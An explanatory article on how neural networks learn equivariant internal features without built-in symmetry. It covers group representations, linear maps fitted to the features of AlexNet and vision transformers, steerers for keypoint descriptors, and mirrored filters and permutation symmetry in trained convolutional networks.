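# How neural networks learn symmetric internal structure that was not built in

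## Groups, features and what it means for a layer to be equivariant

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each result. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs correct on a large set of examples. The numbers that the intermediate layers produce are the network's features, and ordinary training sets no target for them.

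Much data has a symmetry. A photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after mirroring, and the energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule points. Networks trained on such data often learn features that respond to the symmetry in a simple way. For example, mirroring a photograph multiplies its features by a matrix that is nearly the same for every photograph. Engineers sometimes build this behavior into a network, but it also appears in networks where they did not. Describing it exactly requires a few definitions from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

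### Groups and their matrices

A group is a set of transformations that meets the conditions Cohen and Welling (2016) give for symmetries in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. Performing one transformation after another gives a transformation that is also in the set, and each transformation has an inverse. A transformation followed by its inverse is the identity, which changes nothing. The smallest useful example has two members, the identity and a left-to-right reflection. The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four, and adding the reflections makes eight. Shifts of an endless pixel grid by whole numbers of pixels also form a group, since two shifts combine into another shift and every shift can be reversed, but this group is infinite.

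These rules hold only imperfectly for real images. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of rotating an image by a general angle, which pushes parts of it outside the frame, so rotating it back does not restore it. Mirror flips and quarter turns keep all of a square image inside the frame, so they can be undone exactly.

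A group representation connects a group to a network by assigning each transformation g a matrix ρ(g), so that combining transformations corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh). For example, if an image is a long list of pixel values, mirroring it reorders the list, and the matrix that does the reordering has a single 1 in every row and column. Multiplying that matrix by itself gives the identity, because mirroring an image twice restores it. (Machine-learning papers also use "representation" for what a hidden layer computes, but "features" is the safer word for that.) Cohen and Welling (2014) point out in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that without the multiplication rule, two half-turns about the same axis might not give the identity. The matrices would then describe something other than rotation.

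The same group representation can look different in different coordinates. For example, the matrix that swaps two numbers sends (a, b) to (b, a). If we describe the pair by its sum and difference instead, the swap leaves the sum unchanged and flips the sign of the difference, so the representation splits into two one-dimensional pieces that never mix. A piece that cannot be split further is called an irreducible representation. For rotations of a circle, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies of Fourier analysis. Rotating a pattern by an angle θ multiplies its component at frequency l by the complex number exp(ilθ), where the sign of the exponent depends on convention.

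### Equivariance of a network and of its layers

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output by a corresponding, fixed transformation:

f(ρ_in(g)x) = ρ_out(g)f(x), for every g in the group and every input x.

A program that outlines the objects in a photograph should be equivariant to rotation, so that turning the photograph turns the outlines with it. Invariance is the special case in which ρ_out(g) is the identity for every g, so the output does not change. This suits a program that only names the object. Inside a network, however, features can become invariant too early. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out that invariant features cannot show whether parts are in the right spatial arrangement, and a face detector has to check that the eyes are above the mouth.

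The formula can apply to a whole network or to each of its layers. End-to-end equivariance concerns the input and the output and is silent about everything in between. For layerwise equivariance, Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, write the network as an alternation of weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L and a nonlinear function σ, and require a group representation ρ_j on the features of every layer such that

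ρ_j(g)W_j = W_jρ_{j−1}(g),

with σ respecting these group representations too. The task fixes ρ₀ on the input and ρ_L on the output. The ones in between are free: a network counts as layerwise equivariant if any choice of them works. Such a choice is a latent action, the way the group acts on hidden features. Layerwise equivariance implies end-to-end equivariance, because one can carry g through the network a layer at a time until it comes out at the end. The definitions give no such guarantee in the other direction.

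The simplest latent action other than the identity is a permutation action, which only reorders neurons, or channels in a convolutional network (a channel holds one filter's responses across the whole image). It is compatible with the nonlinear step because applying the same function to every neuron and then reordering them gives the same result as reordering first. Hand-designed features from before deep learning already had this property. The HOG descriptor, for example, divides an image into cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, note that mirroring the image swaps the left and right cells and, within each cell, the directions that mirror one another. The resulting permutation matches the mirrored image's features exactly. Olah, Cammarata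 and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe a looser version in a trained image classifier, where ten neurons detect the same curve at ten orientations and rotating the image by the right amount moves the activity from one neuron to the next.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to check by hand, which Bökman and Kahl use in an appendix, computes the absolute value f(x) = |x|. The symmetry is negation, sending x to −x, and the output is invariant under it. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The hidden layer has two neurons with weights 1 and −1, so its features are

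φ(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)),

and the output layer adds them up.

The input 3 gives the features (3, 0) and the input −3 gives (0, 3), both of which sum to 3. Negating any input x swaps the two neurons' values, so a single matrix P, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), describes the change. P times itself is the identity, just as negating twice does nothing. Each layer is also equivariant on its own. Negating the first layer's input has the same effect as changing its weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is the swap P makes. The output layer gives both neurons the same weight, so swapping them doesn't change the output.

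The sum of this hidden layer's two features is |x|, which does not change when x is negated, and their difference is x, which changes sign. The features therefore retain the sign of the input, and only the last layer discards it.

The latent action also depends on the weights. If we double the first neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight, the network still computes |x|, but the inputs 3 and −3 now give (6, 0) and (0, 3). The matrix that maps each of these vectors to the other has rows (0, 2) and (½, 0), so it rescales the neurons as well as swapping them. The same matrix still works for all inputs, and its square is still the identity.

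### Why linearity is the substantial claim

It would be easy to overstate what has happened in this example. Suppose only that the features φ are invertible, meaning that one could in principle recover the input from them. Then a map from the old features to the new ones always exists, namely

M_g = φ∘g∘φ⁻¹.

Read from right to left, this formula recovers the input, transforms it, and computes the features again. Lenc and Vedaldi point this out before they measure anything. Bökman and Kahl add that these maps automatically compose in the same way as the group elements, and that they are the only maps that make φ equivariant. If "equivariant" allowed any map on the features, every invertible layer, even an encryption scheme, would be equivariant to every transformation of the input, and observing equivariance would tell us nothing.

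Features can transform consistently under a symmetry without transforming linearly. For example, negating x turns the single hidden feature φ(x) = eˣ into e⁻ˣ, so M_g is the map that sends y to 1/y. Applying this map twice returns the original value, just as negating x twice does. But the map is not linear. A linear map on a single feature multiplies it by a fixed number, and here the factor would have to be e⁻² at x = 1 and e⁻⁶ at x = 3.

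The claim to test is therefore that one matrix A_g satisfies φ(gx) ≈ A_gφ(x) for all inputs x. Lenc and Vedaldi argue that linearity matters in practice because the next stage of a network, or a classifier attached to the features, usually begins with a linear operation and can easily use or cancel a linear change. It is just as important that the same matrix work for all inputs, because some d × d matrix will always fit up to d images perfectly if their feature vectors are linearly independent, even when there is no structure to find. A good fit is therefore evidence of equivariance only on images that were not used to choose the matrix.

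The matrices must also satisfy A_gA_h = A_gh. If the linear relation holds exactly, this follows on the features that actually occur, because transforming by h and then by g is the same as transforming by gh. Matrices that fit only approximately can violate it because their errors compound, so checking it separately tests whether the fitted matrices form a group representation. For a mirror flip, this means checking that A_g squared is close to the identity.

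### Where a symmetry can come from

One source of equivariance is the architecture. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image. The response of a filter ψ at position x is the sum over positions y of f(y)ψ(y − x), where f is the image. If the image shifts by t, renaming the variable in the sum shows that the new response at x is the old response at x − t, so the features shift with the image. This does not hold for rotation. Cohen and Welling show in their 2016 paper that filtering a rotated image is equivalent to filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way and then rotating the result. A layer with a single filter that looks different after a quarter turn is therefore not equivariant to quarter turns. A layer that contains all four rotated copies of that filter is equivariant, because turning the image only moves responses within and between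 channels. Their group-convolutional network, or GCNN, builds in these copies, which an ordinary convolutional network has to learn.

Even the symmetry that engineers build in is inexact in practice. Image borders and aliasing both disturb it. In aliasing, detail too fine for the pixel grid appears as false coarse detail, which moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of trained image models and found that vision transformers, whose design has no explicit bias towards equivariance, are often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks.

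Engineers can also supply a symmetry through training. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, so that a mirrored photo of a dog appears as often as the original and with the same label. An invariance loss penalises the network for giving different outputs to an image and its transformed copy. Neither method constrains the weights of an individual layer.

Finally, the symmetry may already be in the data, which can mean either of two easily confused things. A transformation may leave the correct answer unchanged, or transformed inputs may be as common as the originals. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with everyday objects. Baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, while coffee mugs mostly stand upright with the handle to one side, though an upside-down mug is still a mug. Rotating a handwritten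 digit can change the correct answer, because orientation distinguishes a 6 from a 9.

To measure how symmetric a collection of data is, Lawrence and colleagues train a classifier to tell original examples from randomly transformed ones. If the data are fully symmetric, the classifier can do no better than chance, 50%. If every object has one standard pose and the group is the four quarter turns, the best possible score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns change nothing. They found that several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes are far from symmetric under rotation. So if an explanation assumes symmetric data, that assumption needs checking unless the data were augmented.

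The symmetry sometimes holds without anyone imposing it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. Moving every month one place along the calendar therefore leaves those frequencies unchanged.

"Not built in" thus always refers to a particular symmetry. A convolutional network has shift symmetry built in, at least approximately, but not flip or rotation symmetry. If it trains on mirrored copies of its images, the flip symmetry comes from augmentation, and training still determines how the layers handle it.

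### What training leaves open

This freedom makes the observations puzzling. The usual training objective compares outputs with correct answers, and an invariance loss compares outputs with one another. Both can push a network towards end-to-end equivariance, but neither rewards a hidden layer for changing by a fixed matrix when the input is transformed. In principle, an early layer could encode a photograph and its mirror image in unrelated ways, as long as later layers mapped both encodings to the right outputs.

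Bökman and Kahl show that in an equivariant network, one can always define a group action on the hidden features if those that lead to the same output are treated as equivalent. But the resulting equivalence classes need not form a space on which matrices, or the network's own layers, can operate. The intuition that a symmetry lost partway through a network cannot be recovered at the end therefore guarantees little about the hidden features.

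Yet the layers between input and output often become equivariant in this linear sense, even though training constrains only the input and output. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fitted one matrix to describe how features change when the input is rotated by a quarter turn, and used its powers for the other turns. This accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the features of three quite different kinds of network. *SEIS* (2026) reports high equivariance scores in the early layers of a standard image classifier. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that an equivariant network must have equivariant layers if its function determines its weights up to known symmetries such as reordering neurons (a property called identifiability). For trained networks in general, they write that "it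 remains unclear when this happens and why".

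## Experiments that fit a linear map to a network's features

The most direct way to find a latent action is to assume that it is linear and estimate it from examples. Lenc and Vedaldi did this with AlexNet, the convolutional image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and their experiment set the pattern for later ones. AlexNet mislabels 75% of upside-down photographs, compared with 43% of upright ones. Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether its features for an upside-down photograph still contain the information needed to classify it, in a form that one fixed linear map can correct.

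### How the fit works

The procedure begins by cutting the trained network at some layer. The part before the cut, φ₁, turns an image into features, and the part after it, φ₂, turns features into a label. Running a set of images x₁, …, xₙ and their transformed copies through φ₁ gives pairs of feature vectors. The fit then looks for a matrix A_g and a constant vector b_g that make

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(gxᵢ), A_gφ₁(xᵢ) + b_g) + λR(A_g)

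as small as possible. Here ℓ measures the mismatch between true and predicted features, and R penalises complicated matrices. With the constant b_g, the map is strictly speaking affine instead of linear.

The penalty matters because A_g has d² entries for d features. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG, a hand-designed descriptor. Flipping an image permutes its HOG features in a known way. Even a small block of HOG cells required about a million coefficients, and they had only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The best results came from letting each predicted feature depend on only five of the original ones, which left 99.8% of the entries at zero. For a half-turn, where an exact permutation exists, this sparse fit had no error, while least squares and ridge regression (which penalises large entries) failed to find the permutation. A poor fit can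 therefore result from the fitting method, even when an exact linear map exists.

In the AlexNet experiments, a "transformation layer" builds in most of the linear map's sparsity. It first moves each feature to the position where the transformation would carry it. For a vertical flip, for example, it swaps the top and bottom rows. It then mixes the channels with a bank of small filters. These filters are the same at every position and are the only part of the layer that has to be learned.

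There are two ways to learn these linear maps. The first matches features, as in the formula above. The second transforms the image, computes φ₁, applies the new layer, passes the result to φ₂, and adjusts the new layer to reduce the network's classification loss. In this version, the layer has to undo the transformation. Both methods keep AlexNet's weights fixed and compute the final score on validation images not used in the fit.

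### What the maps recovered in AlexNet

The table gives the top-1 error for maps trained with the classification loss. This error is the share of images whose highest-ranked label is wrong, and it is 0.43 on unmodified images.

| Map inserted at | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conv1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Conv2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
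| Conv3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Conv4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Conv5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

A linear map at the first convolutional layer corrects all the error caused by a vertical flip, while a map at the fifth corrects three quarters of it. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute the decline to the greater specialisation of later layers, which may make it impossible to correct fully for transformations absent from training. Horizontal flips leave almost no error to correct because the network is already nearly invariant to them. They say the same about shrinking the image, but in their results the map reduces the error from 0.61 to between 0.45 and 0.50.

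The fitted maps also show which channels are invariant. If a channel is the best predictor of itself after the transformation, its row of A_g is close to a row of the identity matrix. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced as many rows as they could with scaled identity rows, stopping before classification performance fell by more than 5%. The replaced rows give these counts of approximately invariant channels:

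| Layer | Channels | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 52 | 53 | 42 |
| Conv2 | 256 | 131 | 45 | 27 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 238 | 132 | 120 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 343 | 124 | 101 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 255 | 47 | 56 |

"Invariant" has a limited meaning here, because the transformation layer has already moved the features to their new positions. At Conv5, mirroring a photograph left to right mirrors the pattern of responses within each channel but hardly mixes the channels. After a vertical flip, most channels have to be predicted from other channels.

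### Why the first layer is an easy case

Lenc and Vedaldi read the features after each layer's filters but before the ReLU. They found maps harder to fit after the ReLU, where no feature can be negative. At Conv1, the features they read are therefore still a linear function of the pixels, which makes the perfect score there much less informative than it looks.

A linear map can exactly relate a network's features for a patch to those for its mirror image even if the network has learned no symmetry. Take a patch of two pixels, p and q, and two arbitrary filters that give the features p + 2q and p. Mirroring the patch swaps the pixels, so the features become 2p + q and q. The matrix with rows (½, 3⁄2) and (½, −½) turns the old features into the new ones for every possible patch, and its square is the identity, as expected for a flip. Yet the filters were not trained, and neither is the mirror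 image of the other. The matrix exists because each mirrored filter is a weighted sum of the original filters. This is guaranteed whenever the filters span the whole space of patches, even if their weights are random. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters are too few to span the space of 11 × 11 pixel patches in three colours, so an exact map is not guaranteed there. However, the transformation layer can also use neighbouring positions, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

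After the ReLU, no linear map takes every patch's features to those of its mirror image. The patches (1, −1) and (2, −1) have the features (0, 1) and (0, 2), so a linear map's output for the second must be twice its output for the first. But the mirrored patches have the features (1, 0) and (3, 0), which differ by a factor of three. Adding a constant to the map doesn't help. The constant would have to be zero, because a blank patch has the features (0, 0) both before and after mirroring.

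This argument does not establish that a linear map exists for Conv2 and later layers, because their features depend on Conv1 outputs that have passed through a ReLU. The results for these deeper layers are therefore better evidence of equivariance than those for Conv1, even though the errors are higher.

### Whether the maps reproduce the features

For the deeper layers, a low classification error shows that φ₂ can use the corrected features, but they might not resemble the features of the untransformed image at all. Lenc and Vedaldi's AlexNet results give some reason to worry about this. From Conv3 onwards, training the maps on the classification loss gave a much lower classification error than training them to match features, but the feature-matching maps produced features significantly closer to the true ones.

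Research on "stitching" has examined the same difficulty. Stitching uses a fitted layer to connect the first part of one network to the last part of another, and tests whether the combination still works. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) requires this layer to be simple, because a test that allows freer fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that simplicity was not enough. They joined layers that were far apart and still reached high accuracy, and they suspected that the fitted layers were producing different features that happened to work.

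Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* by fitting affine maps between layers of the same network. They used ten convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Maps trained on the classification loss gave this result in 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers, while maps that matched features directly gave it every time. They attribute the failures to features unlike those that the later layers normally receive. They did not study transformed images, but their classification-loss maps have the same training objective as the maps in the AlexNet table. The error of 0.51 at Conv5 is therefore good evidence that a linear map can recover class information, but weaker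 evidence that φ₁(gx) ≈ A_gφ₁(x) + b_g.

One of Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments avoids the problem. They fitted rotation maps by matching features on general photographs without cats, then used the maps to estimate how far photographed cat faces were rotated. On randomly rotated faces, the typical error with Conv3 features was 15.0°, against 13.2° when they rotated the image itself and recomputed the features. At Conv5 the errors were 17.4° and 12.9°. Always guessing the same angle gave an error of 86.9°. The maps are clearly imperfect at Conv5, but they carry over to a kind of image that was not used to fit them.

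### Held-out images and untrained networks

The cat experiment is an unusually demanding held-out test, but even a good score on new images does not show that training produced the structure.

Predicting φ(gx) from φ(x) with a linear map means fitting one linear readout for each feature of the transformed image. Such readouts can succeed even when the network is untrained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a sufficiently wide random network allows an accurate linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a random network with about 100 hidden units was enough to recover almost perfectly the two numbers that generated its input.

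For a realistic case, Kutluozen and colleagues used DINOv3, a large vision transformer pretrained without labels. A linear readout of its features recovered the positions of objects in drawn scenes with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, and 0.66 after they tuned the regression penalty. Someone who saw only the 0.66 might well have credited it to learning. These readouts recovered object positions, not transformation maps, so how well an untrained network would do for A_g remains an open question. An easy control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and attribute only the difference to training. Lenc and Vedaldi report no such control.

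### One matrix for a whole group

Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted a separate map for each transformation. They did not check whether the maps compose correctly, for example whether applying the quarter-turn map twice gives the half-turn map. Few others used their method for some time. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues knew of only one other paper that had applied it. Quiroga and colleagues objected that the method assumes an affine map, requires optimisation and is not simple to interpret, and they proposed invariance scores that need no fitted map.

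Erdogan and Lucic made composition part of the fit. Their quarter-turn matrix M minimises

‖φ(gᵖx) − Mᵖφ(x)‖²

averaged over images and over the powers p. They compared M with the identity matrix, which predicts that the features do not change. This baseline is important because a nearly invariant network gets a high R² without any map. The error of the identity baseline is simply the change that the rotation causes, so the two scores together give the share of that change which M explains. The last column of the table follows from their figures in this way.

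| Network and images | R² with M | R² with identity | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy classifier, telescope images | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood-cell transformer, microscope images | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

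Erdogan and Lucic trained the two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on randomly rotated images, and both come close to exact linear equivariance. The vision transformer has a similarly high score of 0.981, but most of it comes from features that barely respond to rotation. For the two networks trained on scientific images, a single matrix explains less than half of rotation's effect on the features. These results support a linear latent action as an approximation whose quality varies greatly between networks.

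Erdogan and Lucic needed the matrix M for a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that rewrites a layer's features as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need separate directions for the same shape at different angles. Their equivariant version learns one description for all angles and uses M to restore the angle. They trained classifiers on the output to detect a given shape in a given orientation. With rotations and flips, and the largest dictionary settings they tried, these classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with at most 0.55 for the other sparse autoencoders. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison may favor their method somewhat, because restoring the angle requires knowing which rotation to apply.

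### Steerers for keypoint descriptors

Image matching is a stricter test of a single matrix. To work out how two photographs of a building relate, a program picks out distinctive points in each and computes a feature vector, or descriptor, for every point. It then pairs points whose descriptors have a high cosine similarity, meaning the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Learned descriptors usually fail if one photograph is on its side.

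In *Steerers*, Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues (2023) froze DeDoDe-B, a descriptor network trained without rotated images, and fitted one 256 × 256 matrix, which they call a steerer, for a quarter turn. They fitted it by maximising the probability of correct matches between randomly rotated photographs, using powers of the matrix for larger turns. To match two new photographs, they tried all four powers and kept the one that gave the most matches.

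They scored the result from 0 to 100 by how accurately the matches revealed the relative position of the two cameras. DeDoDe-B scored 49 on upright pairs. When they rotated the second photograph in each pair, cycling through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees from pair to pair, the score dropped to 12, about a quarter of 49, as one would expect if matching worked only for the unrotated quarter of the pairs. With the steerer, the score rose to 43. The larger DeDoDe-G, which is built on the vision transformer DINOv2, scored 52 on upright pairs and 13 on rotated ones, and the steerer raised the score on rotated pairs only to 31.

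Bökman and colleagues also give a reason why a steerer should exist. Suppose that rotating any two images by the same amount leaves the inner product of their descriptors unchanged. Each rotation then preserves the descriptors' lengths and the angles between them, so an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the descriptor space, maps the original descriptors to those of the rotated images. The theorem they adapt from earlier work also shows that these matrices compose in the same way as the image rotations, and thus form a group representation.

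The condition is plausible for descriptors because matching depends only on inner products. Corners and edges also occur at many angles even in upright photographs, so a descriptor may benefit from treating all angles alike. This predicts that networks which match well when both photographs are rotated together should have good steerers, and the measurements fit the prediction. DeDoDe-B lost only 3 points when both photographs were rotated, and its steerer worked well, while DeDoDe-G lost 7 points and had a worse steerer.

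The most telling result comes from a version of DeDoDe-B retrained on pairs of photographs rotated by equal amounts. Its training never compared a photograph's descriptors with those of a differently rotated one, so it never rewarded any particular relation between them. With this network frozen and a steerer fitted as before, it scored 50 on upright pairs, on pairs rotated together, and on pairs rotated differently. A nearly exact linear action thus arose from a training requirement that involves no matrix. However, descriptors are the network's outputs, and the loss acts directly on their inner products, whereas a classifier's training does not constrain the inner products of its hidden features in the same way.

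The eigenvalues of a steerer are a further check on composition. Four quarter turns restore an image, so the fourth power of the matrix should be the identity, which allows only the eigenvalues 1, −1, i and −i. When Bökman and colleagues trained a descriptor and its steerer together, many of the 256 eigenvalues settled at these values, but some ended up much smaller. Discarding the directions with small eigenvalues did not harm matching, so the violations seem to lie mostly in parts of the feature space that the descriptor hardly uses. The final eigenvalues also depended strongly on the matrix's initialisation. *Affine steerers for structured keypoint description* (2024) extends the definition to general smooth warps of an image, with a matrix that depends on how the warp stretches and turns the area around each point.

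### Vision transformers and repeated steps

In *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) fitted affine maps to the 768 features that DINOv2 uses to summarise a whole image. They rendered 3,000 pairs of images of a scanned object, with the same transformation between the two images in every pair. They fitted the map to 80% of the pairs and scored it on the rest. It explained 71% to 80% of the variance for shifts, 43% to 45% for rotations within the image plane, and about 30% for turns that bring hidden parts of the object into view.

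The 45% for a quarter turn is not comparable with the 98% that Erdogan and Lucic found for another vision transformer, because R² depends on the collection of images. Their images showed different shapes, and much of the variance came from differences between images that rotation hardly affects. With one object, all the variance comes from its position and pose. This dependence on the images is another reason to report the identity baseline. Using one object at a time also means that the held-out images do not test whether the same matrix would work for a different object.

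Lyu and colleagues repeated the fit using only orthogonal matrices. For rotations out of the image plane, the score fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average, and they conclude that no valid linear operator exists. This conclusion is too strong, because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and so cannot shrink an uncertain prediction towards the average. It may therefore score below zero where a general matrix does well. In their own results for a diagonal shift, the orthogonal score was −0.06 and the affine score was 0.71.

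Their test of composition is more informative. They fitted one map for each elementary step, such as a shift by 20 pixels, and then applied these maps one after another in sequences of up to 20 steps. They tested the base versions of DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer, as well as a convolutional ResNet-50. After 20 shifts, the chained maps still explained 81% to 91% of the variance, depending on the network. They explained 55% to 69% when shifts and in-plane rotations were mixed, but only 12% to 25% with three-dimensional rotations. Larger versions of the same networks did little better.

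Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure on three-dimensional rotations to a limit on computation. Under a standard conjecture, a network of fixed depth cannot multiply an arbitrarily long list of such rotations. But the network in these experiments does not need to multiply them, because its input is the final image, in which the object has already undergone every rotation. A simpler explanation is that the one-step maps for these rotations were poor and their errors accumulated.

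## Evidence in the weights: mirrored filters and merging a network with its mirror image

How well a linear map fits a network's features depends partly on the fitting method and the images. The weights provide more direct evidence. If mirroring an image only reorders a layer's channels and flips the pattern within each one, then every filter in the layer must have a mirrored partner or be symmetric itself. Researchers can look for these partners without fitting anything.

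### Families of features in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues did this by hand in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. The ten curve detectors are one of many families they found. Line detectors also come in rotated copies, as do neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Circle detectors recur at many sizes, usually in different layers. Neurons that respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it recur in different colours up to the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs become common, such as neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. This fits the symmetry of photographs, in which an edge can have any angle but a whole dog faces left or right and is rarely upside down.

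The weights between these families have the same symmetry. If T is a transformation that takes each neuron to its copy, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b in the next layer. For example, each late curve detector has positive weights from the earlier detector for the same orientation and negative weights from the one for the opposite orientation. For a late detector turned by 90 degrees, the corresponding weights come from earlier detectors that are also turned by 90 degrees, and their spatial arrangement turns with them. Networks with built-in equivariance impose this same equation on their weights.

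Inspection can establish that particular copies exist, and rotating images can confirm a family, as it did for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues worried that qualitative work might mislead them, so as a further test they trained a new network in which half the neurons had to have 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor, but it developed counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. This supports their view that each family in InceptionV1 is one feature in many orientations.

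But inspection cannot establish how much of a network has this structure. Olah and colleagues searched for families, chose some of their examples because the weights were especially clean, and did not count the neurons without copies. They also note that some families have "holes" where a copy is missing, that one copy may have slightly different connections from the others, and that some families, such as short-snouted and long-snouted dogs, do not correspond to a group. A layer could contain dozens of clear families and still be far from equivariant because of its other neurons. Settling this requires a measurement that includes every channel of every layer.

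### The equation that mirrored filters satisfy

Bökman and Kahl developed such a measurement for horizontal flips. It starts from an exact condition on the weights. Write τ for the flip and ψ for the kernel of a convolutional layer, which contains one small filter for every pair of an input channel and an output channel. As with rotation, one can mirror the filters instead of the image and then mirror the result:

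ψ ∗ τ(x) = τ(τ(ψ) ∗ x),

where ∗ stands for filtering and τ(ψ) is the kernel with every filter mirrored.

Now suppose that mirroring the image has two effects on the features that enter the layer: it flips the pattern within each channel and reorders the channels by a permutation matrix P₀. Suppose it does the same to the features that leave the layer, with a permutation matrix P₁. The layer is equivariant if

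ψ ∗ τ(P₀x) = τ(P₁(ψ ∗ x)) for every x.

By the previous rule, the left side equals τ(τ(ψ) ∗ P₀x). Removing the outer flip from both sides leaves τ(ψ) ∗ P₀x = P₁(ψ ∗ x). Since this holds for every x, the kernels themselves must agree, so τ(ψ)P₀ = P₁ψ. The inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose, which gives

τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀ᵀ.

This equation, known as the kernel constraint, means that mirroring all the filters in a layer has the same effect as reordering the layer's input and output channels.

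In the first layer P₀ is the identity, because mirroring a photograph does not exchange its red, green and blue channels. Every first-layer filter must therefore be symmetric or have a mirrored twin. For example, among the one-pixel-high filters (1, 0, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1), mirroring exchanges the first two, which detect edges of opposite direction, and leaves the third unchanged. If a second-layer channel takes input from the first edge detector through the filter (3, 1, 0), the constraint requires a partner channel that takes input from the other edge detector through (0, 1, 3), unless the channel is its own partner and has both connections. Olah and colleagues observed this relation between families, with T as the flip.

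A layer that satisfies the constraint is a GCNN layer, even if no one designed it to be one. Restricting the search to permutations loses little generality in a ReLU network, since ReLU is compatible only with permutations combined with positive rescaling. Bökman and Kahl ignored the rescaling, so they could have missed some matches, but this omission is probably minor because training tends to balance the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

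They illustrate the constraint with the 64 first-layer filters of two trained VGG11s, which are convolutional classifiers with 11 layers. In the network trained with an invariance loss, each filter is symmetric or has a close mirrored twin. In the one trained only with flip augmentation, the twins are recognisable but less alike. The second layers differ in the same way.

### The permutation conjecture

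Pictures of filters become hard to interpret in deeper layers, where each filter has many input channels. Bökman and Kahl therefore compare a whole network with its mirror image. They expect the two to match because of a conjecture about separately trained networks.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes a network's parameters but not its function. For example, the two-neuron network for |x| has first-layer weights (1, −1). A second network with weights (−1, 1) computes the same function with its neurons in the other order. Averaging these weights gives (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we first swap the neurons in one of them, the two networks are identical and averaging leaves the function unchanged. Large networks have far more possible orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa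 (2022) estimate that ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, has about 10^55,109.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier lies between any two of them. A barrier is the extra loss of a network whose weights lie on the straight line between two others, compared with the loss expected from the two endpoints. The formal conjecture covers only networks above some unspecified width (the number of neurons or channels per layer).

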